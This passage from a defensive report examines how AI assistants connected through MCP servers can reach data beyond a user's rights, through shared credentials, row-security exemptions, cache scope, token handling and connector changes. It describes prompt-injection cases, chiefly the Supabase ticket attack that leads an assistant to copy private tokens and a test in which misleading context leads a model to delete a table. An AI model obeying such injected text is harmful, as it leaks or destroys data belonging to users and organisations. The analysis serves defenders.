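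Under their rule, including more documents means serving fewer users. Suppose a firm has 50 employees. All of them may read 100 handbook pages, 20 may also read 1,000 Sales documents, and two of those 20 may also read 400 Payroll documents.

| Training documents | Number of documents | People who may use the model | Documents × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Handbook and Sales | 1,100 | 20 | 22,000 |
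| Handbook, Sales and Payroll | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 |

If no administrator specifies who should get the model, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the largest product in the last column. Here, 20 people get a model and the other 30 do not. Finding the best combination is very slow for a large firm with many overlapping permission lists, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct list of permitted readers, a program finds every document that all of those readers may open, then adds anyone else who may open all those documents. It keeps the combination with the largest product. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's data, uses an initial version of this method.

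The rule also causes problems once the model is in use. If the firm stops one of the 20 users from seeing a Sales document, it has to take the model away from that person or train a new model without the document. If a conversation includes someone who isn't entitled to the model, such as a customer, the assistant has to switch to a general public model and loses everything the training added.

### When the user's existing access is too wide

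All these filters assume the user's permissions are correct. *Oversharing* means people have access nobody intended them to have. For example, someone at the firm may have shared a folder with all staff years ago and later saved a redundancy plan in it. Dana has always been able to open that plan, but she didn't know it existed. When she asks the assistant to help with next year's goals, the search finds the plan. In the earlier formula, the service has calculated the intersection correctly, but U is too large.

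Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files and email, has made the problem of overshared files widely known. According to John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, Microsoft says Copilot shows only company data the user already has permission to view. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot. Typical causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed for years.

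Agents make it easier for employees to use access they already had. John quotes Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, who argues that companies relied on friction to deter curious employees, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury reports many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He gives no count, and Zenity sells protection against this problem.

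Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering". In November 2026 Microsoft listed oversharing among the risks that company boards consider the biggest obstacles to adopting AI. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites and files, is the source that Copilot and Microsoft's agents cite most often. Microsoft has been adding tools to address oversharing, and administrators can now ask their own assistant to find overshared sites and list them by priority.

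Many companies connect agents before they do this kind of check. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data. Syskit and CoreView both sell software for managing Microsoft 365, so they benefit from such worries. Neither figure measures how often an assistant has revealed an overshared document.

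A different kind of failure became public in February 2026. As John recounts, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, which the companies' data-protection policies should have prevented. The emails were in the users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, which they were entitled to read, so Copilot stayed within U but exceeded O, the organisation's limit on what assistants may process. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

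A firm that finds an overshared folder can quickly exclude it from the assistant's search. That makes an accidental discovery less likely, but anyone with the link can still open the files, and so can any other tool that acts with that person's access. Correcting the folder's permissions fixes both problems, but it takes longer because somebody has to decide who needs each folder, and the person who shared it may have left.

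## What goes wrong when the tool uses a shared or privileged credential?

Each check described so far works only if the service can identify the user behind a request. Sales compares Dana's role and region with the deal, and a document search compares her groups with the file's list of readers. If the integration layer calls Sales with a service credential, the request identifies only the layer, so Sales applies the layer's rights. If those rights cover all 200 deals, Sales returns deal 118, the confidential acquisition, no matter which user asked for it.

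The layer can still protect the deal by looking up Dana's rights before it calls Sales, since she signed in to the layer. But it then has to rebuild every check that Sales already runs for its human users. It must find her role, apply the regional rule, leave out confidential deals and copy every later change to those rules. If the layer has 50 tools and its developers get this right in 98% of them, one tool exposes records. If the layer had sent a token that carried Dana's identity, Sales would have refused the request despite the mistake.

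*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the service credential as the normal arrangement for MCP, in which the MCP server holds the credentials and the systems behind it authorise each request by the server's identity alone. This description fits any server that keeps a single key in its configuration, but it is too broad for MCP as a whole because some servers obtain a separate token for each user.

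### GitHub's installation tokens

A GitHub App is a program that people install on their own account or their organisation's. It can call GitHub with either of two kinds of token. With a *user access token*, the app acts for one person and the intersection rule described earlier applies. With an *installation access token*, the app acts as itself, and according to GitHub, only the app's permissions determine whether a request succeeds.

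Suppose an app may write to a private repository:

| Token the app uses | The person asking may only read | The person asking has no access |
|---|---|---|
| User access token | The app can read | GitHub refuses |
| Installation access token | The app can write | The app can write |

An installation token carries the app's permissions rather than a user's, so it suits an unattended job better than a chat assistant. Developers may still be tempted to use one for an assistant, because employees then don't each have to sign in. The assistant could then change code for someone who isn't even allowed to read it, unless the developer checks that person's rights before each call.

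GitHub limits how broad an app's access becomes. A new app has no permissions by default. If its developer adds one later, the owner of each account that has installed the app must approve the change, and until then the installation keeps its old permissions. GitHub also offers narrower alternatives to its strongest permissions, such as "Repository creation" for an app that would otherwise need "Administration".

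But these limits are the same for every user, so a layer that relies on them alone is safe only if the app is allowed to do no more than its least privileged user. At Dana's firm, the app would be limited to her three action-app pairs, and Omar's assistant would be as limited as hers.

### When one user's approval works for everyone

A server can also end up sharing one user's access with others. Suppose Omar connects an MCP server to Payroll, and the server stores the access he approved. If the server doesn't check who is calling, Dana's assistant can later call it and read salaries with Omar's rights. This can happen even if nobody steals a credential and Payroll works correctly. Huang and colleagues call this *caller identity confusion*.

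Researchers built a program that finds where in a server's code a tool call leads to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and traces whether the code checks the caller first. The program also ran selected tools to test whether calls succeeded under an existing authorisation. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had no authorisation check or reused an earlier authorisation without tying it to the caller.

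That share is not an estimate of how many companies leak data this way. Many MCP servers run on one person's laptop, where the only caller is usually the person who approved the access. Reuse does little harm there unless another program on the machine can reach the server. On a server that a whole department shares, reuse gives Dana and Omar the same access. The researchers also examined 87 well-known MCP-related projects, each with over 1,000 stars on GitHub, and found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

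### Row-level security

A database can apply some of a user's rights itself, which would save the layer from rebuilding them. *Row-level security* attaches a rule to a table, and the database tests every row against that rule before it returns or changes anything. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database, gives several small examples. Adapted to Dana's firm, one could look like this:

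```sql
CREATE TABLE deals (id int, region text, notes text);
ALTER TABLE deals ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_region ON deals
  USING (region = (SELECT region FROM staff WHERE login = current_user));

CREATE POLICY admin_all ON deals TO admin
  USING (true);
```

The first policy looks up the current user's region in a separate `staff` table and allows only deals from that region. The second allows every deal for members of the `admin` role, including Omar. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with "or", so a user can see a row if either policy allows it. The same test applies to changes, so Dana can't move one of her deals to another region.

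The important term is `current_user`, the database account that runs the query. If the integration layer connects with an account of its own, `current_user` is that account, even when Dana asked the question. The results for the same query, `SELECT * FROM deals`, would be:

| Deal | Region | Run as Dana | Run as Omar | Run as the layer's account | Run as the layer's account, exempt from row security |
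|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | Head office | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| 121 | North | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| 134 | South | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible |

The layer's account has no entry in `staff`, so the first policy allows it no rows and the table looks empty. A developer testing the connection may think something is broken and exempt the account. The tool then works, but every user can see every deal.

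An account can gain an exemption in several ways, some of them without anybody intending it:

- **Superusers** always bypass row security.
- **Roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute** always bypass it too. The attribute exists for this purpose.
- **The table's owner** bypasses it by default. The account that an application uses to create its tables owns them, so a layer that borrows that account is exempt from the start. The owner can accept the policies by setting `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` on the table.
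- **Views** can carry their owner's exemption to other people. A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW*, the database by default checks the view owner's permissions on the underlying tables and applies the row policies for that owner.

Views are easy to overlook because the policy on the table is correct. Suppose the account that owns `deals` also creates a view called `open_deals`, and the firm lets analysts read it. Dana gets only her own region from `deals` but every region from `open_deals`, because the view reads the table with its owner's rights. Sometimes a developer wants this, for example to let analysts read regional totals without giving them access to individual deals. To apply Dana's rights instead, the developer turns on the view's `security_invoker` option, which is off by default. Rasheed (2022) added the option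 to PostgreSQL in March 2022 in *Add support for security invoker views*.

Row security also doesn't cover every operation. It doesn't apply to `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, so an account with that right could erase deals it can't read. Checks for duplicate keys ignore the policies too, so a refused insertion can reveal that a hidden row exists. If an administrator switches row security off for a table, its policies stay in place but have no effect, so the presence of policies doesn't show that the table is protected.

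A policy that consults a second table, as this one does, also has a timing gap. Suppose the firm moves Dana from North to South and, in the same transaction, adds a secret note to deal 121. If Dana requests that deal at the same moment with a query that locks the row, the query waits for the transaction to finish. It can then return the new note because the policy still tests her old region. PostgreSQL's documentation describes several remedies, but each requires extra permissions or reduces speed.

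The policies work as intended for an assistant only if the layer runs each query as the person asking. With PostgreSQL, it can switch roles (`SET ROLE dana`) before the query. But if the model writes its own SQL, it could also write the command that switches back, so the layer has to fix the identity in a way the model's SQL can't undo. The simplest way is to use a connection that never had broader rights than that person's.

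### The Supabase demonstration

A demonstration in July 2025 involved a correct set of row policies and an assistant that was exempt from them. Supabase runs a database platform built on PostgreSQL and publishes an MCP server for it. General Analysis, a security company, imagined a business that keeps its customer-support tickets in Supabase. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an article from a seller of access controls, separates the three parties:

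| Who | Database role | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|
| A customer, who is the attacker | `anon` | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| A human support agent | A limited support role | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| A developer's AI assistant | `service_role` | Any query on any table, because row security doesn't apply |

Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes an attack in which a customer files a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. When a developer later asks the assistant in Cursor to list recent tickets, it may follow those instructions, read a private table of access tokens, and copy the contents into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

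In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase replied that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying the policies "remain fully enforced". But it accepted that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, and that the one in question did.

Supabase explained the mechanism correctly. The database correctly applied its rules, which exempt `service_role`. The developer who connected the assistant already had that access and could have run the same queries by hand. The assistant therefore never exceeded its user's rights, so limiting it to those rights would not have stopped the attack.

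General Analysis was right about the result. A customer who could read only one ticket obtained the contents of a private table. The business's policies did not prevent this because they applied to every account except the one the tool used. The absence of reported leaks is weak evidence that none have happened, since a leak of this kind consists of valid queries from an authorised account and a business might not notice it.

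With a narrower credential, such as the support agent's role, the assistant could have listed the tickets but not opened the table of tokens. It might still have copied one customer's messages into another's ticket, since support staff may read both. A read-only connection, as Willison points out, stops the assistant from writing the stolen data back into the database. But Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, and the assistant may have other tools that can send data out.

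Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It said these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice became never to connect an agent directly to production data. That advice is sound for a developer building an app, but it doesn't help a firm whose assistant has to work with live tickets. Supabase also planned two improvements that would suit such a firm better: access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and an MCP server that uses a project's existing row policies.

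### One client identity for everyone

Sharing can also go wrong when users consent to a connection. Many outside services don't let new programs register themselves automatically. An MCP server that connects to such a service registers once, receives a fixed client identifier and uses it for every assistant that connects through it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this server a proxy and explains how an attacker can use it to skip a user's consent. If Sales were an outside service, the attack on Dana would go as follows:

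1. Dana connects her assistant through the proxy. The authorization server for Sales asks for her consent, then stores a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the proxy's identifier.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts a sign-in for this new client.
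4. Dana clicks it. The proxy forwards her to the authorization server under its usual identifier. The server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use Sales as Dana.

The proxy is another confused deputy, because it uses the approval Dana gave for one program to act for another. Limiting the proxy to Dana's rights doesn't help, since the attacker wants nothing beyond those rights.

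The attack works only when the proxy uses one fixed identifier, the proxy lets clients register themselves, the outside service stores consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't get consent for each client. The last condition is the easiest for the proxy's developer to change. The Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding anyone to the outside service. For a new client, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the result. Dana would then at least have a chance to notice that she never asked to connect anything.

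Tests of live servers suggest that some of these conditions are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and let clients register themselves. Of these, 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous registrant, 72 didn't display the return address when asking for consent, and 81 obtained access to an outside service on the user's behalf, as the proxy does.

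### Passing the user's token on

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids *token passthrough*, which here would mean forwarding the token from Dana's assistant to Sales unchanged. A developer might try this to make Sales apply Dana's rights, since the assistant already sends the layer a token with each call. An MCP server must not accept a token that wasn't issued for that server.

A token names its intended recipient, called its *audience*, so that other services can reject it. Passthrough works only if either the layer or Sales ignores that field. If Dana's token names Sales, the layer has to accept tokens meant for Sales, and an attacker who steals any Sales token could use it with the layer's tools to extract data. If the token names the layer, Sales has to accept tokens meant for the layer. Once several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens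 found there to access the others.

Forwarding can also make an incident harder to investigate, because the logs at Sales may show requests that seem to come from another program, with no sign of the layer that sent them. Any limit that Sales applies to a particular program, such as a maximum number of requests per minute, may also fail.

Passthrough and the service credential thus lose different halves of the information that Sales needs:

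| What the layer presents to Sales | Can Sales apply Dana's rights? | Can Sales identify the layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service credential | No | Yes |
| Dana's token, forwarded unchanged | Yes, if it accepts the token | Not reliably |
| A new token for Sales, from a token exchange that records the layer as the actor | Yes | Yes |

Token exchange takes more work because the authorization server has to support it and the firm has to configure it. For an outside service, the layer can instead send Dana through a second sign-in and store a separate token for her. This works as long as the layer uses her token only for her requests.

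### What researchers have measured

Zhou and colleagues, in their May 2026 study, measured how MCP servers authenticate the programs that call them. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that catalogue machines on the internet. They then sent each one the opening message of the protocol. From the replies they identified 7,973 live servers:

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
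|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The count looks reliable, since a manual review of 100 servers found only one that wasn't an MCP server. It is less clear what the count implies for company data. Most of the open servers the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database, intended for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve over 5,000 records with names, addresses and telephone numbers. Servers on private networks, where a firm would normally keep such a system, mostly don't appear in these search engines.

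A static key is especially concerning when several people share it, because the server can't tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues note that such keys are common on servers with only one user, where they are much safer. Their table covers only the connection between the assistant and the server. A server that requires OAuth on that connection may still call Sales with a single key that has full access.

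Researchers found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested in depth. Those 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers and not a random sample. Strict company access controls kept the researchers from testing 316 other servers, which may well have been better protected.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an August audit by an independent researcher, reports a worse figure, with 380 of 414 fully tested servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including software registries and certificate records, confirmed 640 live servers during four scans in July, and fully tested 414 of them.

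Some of the servers that lacked OAuth still required a static token or a key, although Padilla's discussion at one point calls servers without OAuth "unauthenticated". Padilla's count of servers that needed no credential at all covers only one of the four scans, where it was 106 of 464 (23%).

The way Padilla chose servers also pushes the 91.8% upwards. The audit left out servers that rejected its probes, as servers with working OAuth are likely to do. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, which kept such servers, about 70% lacked OAuth. The share without OAuth in Padilla's pool would have been 59% if all 226 untested servers had used it, and 95% if none had. That range still omits servers that demanded a sign-in before Padilla could confirm them. The servers also change quickly, and 41.6% of those in the third scan were gone three days later.

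In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined the connection between the server and its database. From two public collections with 10,862 entries, they retrieved the code of 254 servers that use SQL databases. They sorted database operations into three levels: reading, changing data, and administration (such as deleting whole tables). For each server, they compared the level its setup instructions specify with the highest level they could find in its code.

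The instructions for 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%) called for more privileges than the code used. Instructions for 47 servers called for root, superuser or all privileges, though 31 of those servers only read and inserted rows. One set of instructions recommended a superuser account for a server that reads three tables of metadata. The code of 46 servers (18.1%) contained database passwords or complete connection strings.

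The comparison may overstate the excess for some servers. Many offer a general tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, and a search of the code can't show which queries the model will write later. Setup instructions also show only what the developer recommends. A careful administrator can create a narrower account instead, though people trying out a new tool often copy the instructions unchanged.

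Ma and colleagues also showed why excess privileges matter. They gave an analytics server a database account with administrative rights, though the server only needed read access. Misleading text in the model's context led the model to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log accurately recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account, but this gave little help in spotting the attack.

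Their remedy works in the operating system of the machine that runs the server. An administrator sets a maximum level for each server program, and the operating system blocks any database command above it, whatever the account allows. This added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced typical throughput by 13.6%. If a reporting server and a maintenance server share one account, each still gets its own limit. But the remedy can't separate Dana from Omar, since everyone who uses the same server program shares the same limit. It also classifies each command by its first keyword, so a command that begins with `SELECT` but calls a function that alters data would count as reading.

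None of these studies tested whether a server checks a user's right to a particular record. The two-account test described earlier would reveal this, but the tester has to know which records each account may open. That is easy to learn at one cooperating firm and very hard across thousands of strangers' servers. A server could use OAuth without any known flaw, connect to its database with a read-only account, and still return deal 118 to Dana. Conversely, a server that Zhou and colleagues counted under static keys might hold only Dana's personal key, and the service behind it would then apply her rights to every record.

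## How can the limit fail after access has been granted?

A service can work out Dana's limit correctly when she connects her assistant and still apply the wrong limit an hour later, because her job or the connector may have changed.

### Rights that outlast the role

Some authorization servers copy a user's roles into the access token so that services can read them without a lookup. Suppose Dana's AI assistant uses a token that lasts 60 minutes and lists her as an analyst, a role that lets her edit deals in Sales. At minute 10, the firm moves her to a job with no access to Sales. The token still lists her old role, so the assistant can keep editing deals for up to 50 more minutes. If the Sales website looks up roles on every visit, Dana herself loses access at once, and her assistant has more rights than she does until the token expires.

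With a token that lasts L minutes, the assistant keeps a lost right for at most L minutes, and for L/2 on average if role changes come at random moments. A firm can shorten the delay in several ways:

| Method | How long the assistant keeps the lost right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token with the role copied in | Up to 60 minutes (50 in Dana's case) | One renewal an hour |
| 5-minute token with the role copied in | Up to 5 minutes | 12 renewals an hour |
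| Revocation signal | Until the signal arrives, or until the token expires if the signal gets lost | Every service must receive signals and remember them |
| Live check on each call | Until the next call | A lookup for every call, and a dependence on the lookup service |

Short tokens are the simplest change, because the client can renew them in the background without asking Dana. For 1,000 employees over an eight-hour day, 5-minute tokens mean 96,000 renewals instead of 8,000. The authorization server also has to look up Dana's current role at each renewal. If it copies the role from the record of her original sign-in, she keeps that role for as long as the client keeps renewing the token.

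The system where the firm manages roles can send a revocation signal telling each service to stop accepting Dana's token. This removes all the access the token provides, although her change of job ended only some of it. Model Context Protocol warns that revoking a token with very broad scopes disrupts every workflow that depends on it. If Dana's assistant had a separate token for Sales, the firm could revoke that one without disrupting her work in Support.

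A live check ignores any role in the token. The token only identifies Dana, and Sales looks up her current permissions on each call, as Noloco does for its data admins. Google reported that a typical permission check takes about 3 milliseconds, so a task with 20 tool calls would take about 60 milliseconds longer, which is very little compared with the seconds a model spends writing. Reliability is a harder problem, because when the lookup service fails, Sales has to either refuse everyone or rely on old data. A firm could reasonably require live checks for edits, deletions and confidential records, and accept permissions that are a few minutes out of date for ordinary reading.

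Even a live check covers only the moment when it runs. If Dana's assistant starts a 20-minute export just before she changes jobs, the export will finish unless the program checks her access again partway through. Anything the assistant has already read also stays in the conversation, where she can keep asking about it.

Live role checks don't stop an attacker with a stolen token, because the victim's role hasn't changed. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers' assistants manage their hosting accounts. The attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. Short token lifetimes and fast revocation help because they reduce how long a thief can use a token.

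### Answers stored for somebody else

A *cache* keeps a copy of an earlier answer so that a program doesn't have to request it again. MCP's July 2026 version introduced standard rules for caches, which Model Context Protocol's *Caching* sets out. They apply to six kinds of reply, including the list of tools, the list of *resources* (documents and other data that a server offers for reading) and the contents of a resource. Each reply must carry two fields. `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the reply as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines who may share it:

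- **"public"** lets any client or shared gateway store the reply and give it to any user, even if the first user had to sign in to get it.
- **"private"** restricts reuse to the same authorization context, so a request with a different access token needs a different cache.

A cache looks up a stored reply by the request's method and parameters, which can be identical for two people with different rights. Suppose Dana and Omar both connect through the firm's gateway. The server lists deletion tools only for administrators, but its developer has marked the list "public" and set it to expire after five minutes.

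1. At 9:00 Omar's assistant requests the list of tools. The server returns a list that includes `delete_deal`, and the gateway stores it.
2. At 9:02 Dana's assistant sends the same request. The gateway returns Omar's list without contacting the server.
3. Dana's assistant calls `delete_deal`. Tool calls aren't among the six cacheable kinds of reply, so this request does reach the server, which should refuse it.

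If Dana had connected first, Omar would have lacked his deletion tools for five minutes. A list that varies by user therefore has to be "private".

The refusal in step 3 depends on an ordinary access check. MCP requires servers to have such checks and forbids them to rely on `cacheScope` alone. But a check can't protect a resource that the server has wrongly marked "public". If Omar opens a salary table with that marking and the gateway stores it, Dana gets the table from the gateway, and the check that would have refused her never runs.

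#### What happens when the marking is missing

The rules began as a proposal, *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), which is inconsistent about a missing `cacheScope`. A comment in its schema gives "public" as the default, but its compatibility section makes the field compulsory because there is "no safe default" for older servers. The final rules also require servers to send the field, and they give clients no default to use if it is missing.

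MCP's official software kits use the cautious value by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a server built with the Python kit sends a lifetime of zero and "private" unless its developer chooses otherwise, so nobody reuses its replies. Model Context Protocol lists the same defaults for the TypeScript kit, in *Cache responses*, and for the PHP kit.

The independent Go kit mcpkit still follows the comment in the proposal. Its guide, *List TTL Migration*, says that clients treat a missing scope as "public". This is harmless if the lifetime is also missing, because clients treat a missing lifetime as zero. But one mcpkit setting adds a lifetime without a scope. If a developer used it for a list that depends on the user's role, a client that followed the guide could share one user's list with everyone until the lifetime ran out. The guide does warn that such lists must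 be "private", giving the example of a customer database that shows different tools to different roles.

#### Shared stores

Correct markings also work only if the program that stores the replies keeps each user's private entries separate. By default, each client in the Python and TypeScript kits has its own cache in memory. A company that runs a gateway may replace these caches with one shared store, and the gateway then has to label each private entry with the user it belongs to. The Python kit does not accept a custom store without such a label. The TypeScript kit allows it, with a warning that the store can then serve one user's private documents to another.

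The label should come from a verified credential, such as the user identifier in a validated token. If the gateway took it from the request, Dana could get Omar's entries by sending his name.

The kits also differ on entries marked "public". The TypeScript kit shares them among all users of a server. The Python kit keeps even these separate unless the gateway's developer turns sharing on, because a server that wrongly marked one customer's data "public" would otherwise leak it to the others. Model Context Protocol describes the marking as a label that does not itself prevent access.

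Separating users doesn't remove stale rights, because Dana has the same identifier after she changes jobs. Her client can keep showing her a stored document until its lifetime expires, which can take up to 24 hours, the maximum in both kits. A server can send a notification that makes clients discard a stored document, but it normally does so only when the document changes. The firm's developers would have to make it also send one when Dana's rights change, or give sensitive documents a lifetime of zero.

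### Asana's 2025 fault

Asana, which makes project-management software, had a fault in its MCP server that may have shown one company's data to another. The server had been running for 34 days before Asana found the fault:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Asana launches the server |
| June 4 | Asana finds the fault and takes the server offline |
| June 16 | Asana notifies customers who may have been affected |
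| June 17 | The server is available again |

The first three dates come from UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers. The last comes from IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which reproduces Asana's status messages. Asana's developer page *MCP Server* had described the product as an experimental beta that might have bugs.

Asana disclosed that a bug in its own code, not a hack, could have exposed information from one customer's account to MCP users in other accounts. The exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana told the news site BleepingComputer the bug affected about 1,000 customers. That is under 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's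 data, but Asana asked customers to look for such data and delete it.

Asana also reset every connection to the server, which revoked all existing access. Customers who wanted to use the server again had to reconnect manually.

The notice didn't explain what was wrong with the code, and Asana offered a fuller account only on request, so outsiders guessed. SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter from a security-training organisation, attributed the fault to "incomplete access control enforcement", which fits the facts but could describe almost any leak. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* blames a cache that returned stored answers without checking again which customer was asking, and says that "a single line of code" exposed the data. Adversa AI sells AI security services and cites no statement from Asana for either claim. The cache explanation is one of several plausible ones.

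#### Why correct roles don't help

Each customer of a shared service is a *tenant*, and the service must keep each tenant's data separate. Suppose the Sales app is a shared service that numbers each tenant's deals from 1. Dana's firm is tenant A, and an unrelated company is tenant B. Her assistant requests deal 121, which Dana is allowed to open.

1. The service looks up Dana's role and correctly finds that she is an analyst.
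2. It correctly determines that analysts in her region may read deal 121.
3. It fetches deal 121, but because of a bug it uses the tenant from the previous request, which was B.
4. It returns B's deal to Dana.

Dana's role was correct, so changing it could not prevent this. Even if the firm let her do nothing but read that one deal, the same bug would still return B's deal.

In terms of the earlier formula, the service hasn't fully identified the object. If 1,000 tenants each have a deal 121, the pair (read, deal 121) matches 1,000 records, and Dana may read only one of them. The pair has to be (read, deal 121 of tenant A). The service should take the tenant from the verified token, because the model could write the wrong one in a tool's arguments. It should then use that tenant in every later step, including the search for the record and the key used to cache the answer.

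A fault of this kind would match Asana's description, in which MCP users who stayed within their own permissions could still receive another company's data, but that doesn't show that Asana's code failed at this step.

### Handles that work for anyone

MCP servers use the handles described earlier to keep track of things such as a half-finished export between calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a handle is passed as an ordinary tool argument, so the model reads it and writes it out again. The handle can therefore end up in a chat transcript or in anything else the assistant writes.

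Suppose Omar asks his assistant to export the payroll. The server starts the export and returns the handle `exp_7f3a`, which the assistant includes in a progress note on a support ticket. Dana's assistant reads the ticket and calls `get_export` with the handle. The server confirms that Dana has signed in and may use `get_export`, which analysts need for their own reports, and then returns everyone's salaries.

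The Model Context Protocol calls the deliberate version of this *state handle hijacking*. The main remedy it gives is to have the server store each item under both the user's identifier and the handle, so Omar's export is stored under `omar:exp_7f3a`. When Dana's assistant presents the handle, the server takes her identifier from her token, looks for `dana:exp_7f3a` and finds nothing. This works even if the attacker knows the whole handle.

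If one person can belong to several tenants, the key also needs to include the tenant. For example, Dana has a side business with its own account, and a handle from one account shouldn't work in the other.

A handle tied to a user can still work after that user loses the right to the data. If the firm demotes Omar while the payroll export is running, he can still use `omar:exp_7f3a` to get the file. The server has to check his current rights when he collects the file, or delete unfinished work when his role changes.

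### Connectors that change after approval

All these faults can occur while the connector stays the same, but connectors also change. Antipov (2026) wrote in a July news story for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* ("You think you know what rights you gave your AI agent"), that the rights of a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed within six weeks without warning to users.

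From mid-May to the end of June, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already available in Claude and ChatGPT and found changes in 931 of them, or 37% (*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*). PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming.

The headline about rights goes further than the study. The 37% includes every kind of change that PromptArmor recorded, and many of them leave the assistant's permissions as they were:

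| Change to an existing connector | Number | Does OAuth require new consent? |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 | No, if the token already has the scope they need |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 | No |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 | No |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 | No |
| New scopes requested | 86 | Normally yes, because existing tokens don't contain them |
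| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 | No, if the token already has a scope for writing |

The clearest examples of expanded power are the 21 connectors that gained write access after being read-only, which make up 0.8% of the total. The new scopes seem to come mostly from a few products. PromptArmor lists 33 new scopes for Slack, 16 for the finance company Brex and 8 for the file-storage service Dropbox, which would be 57 of the 86 if that count includes all three products.

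The "every 9 minutes" figure also counts changes across all the connectors, so any single connector changed much less often. It comes to about 6,700 changes over six weeks, or an average of fewer than three per connector. Most connectors didn't change at all, but a few changed very often. Datadog, a monitoring service, had 310 changes across the two assistants.

Some of the individual cases would matter to any administrator who had approved the earlier version:

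| Connector | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Dropbox | Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Miro (online whiteboards) | Tools that can write | 1 | 15 |
| Google Drive | Tools marked destructive | 9 | 16 |

A new tool can start working under a scope its user approved earlier, as with the unused scopes that Cloud 66 accepts, but only within the limits of the user's role. If the Sales connector gains a tool that deletes deals, Omar's assistant may be able to use it immediately, but Dana's can't.

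A server can widen a permission without adding a tool. If the `sales:edit` scope used to cover closing dates and the server's developers later extend it to prices, every existing token with that scope can change prices, provided its user is allowed to. The Model Context Protocol lists silent changes in what a scope means among common mistakes.

Rewritten descriptions are harder to judge. They influence which calls the model makes, but not which calls a service will accept. Instructions that a connector adds to the model's context have the same effect. In one of PromptArmor's examples, the connector for a product called Aleph includes an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool returns poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with, and a permission cap wouldn't stop the model from sending it.

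A firm's gateway can detect many of these changes by recording each tool's name, description and input format at approval. When a later list differs, the gateway holds back the changed tools until somebody reviews them. A firm with 30 typical connectors could expect about 11 of them to change in six weeks, so it would probably have to review new write tools and new instructions first. The gateway cannot detect a change to the code behind a tool if the supplier leaves the tool's description alone.

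### A test matrix

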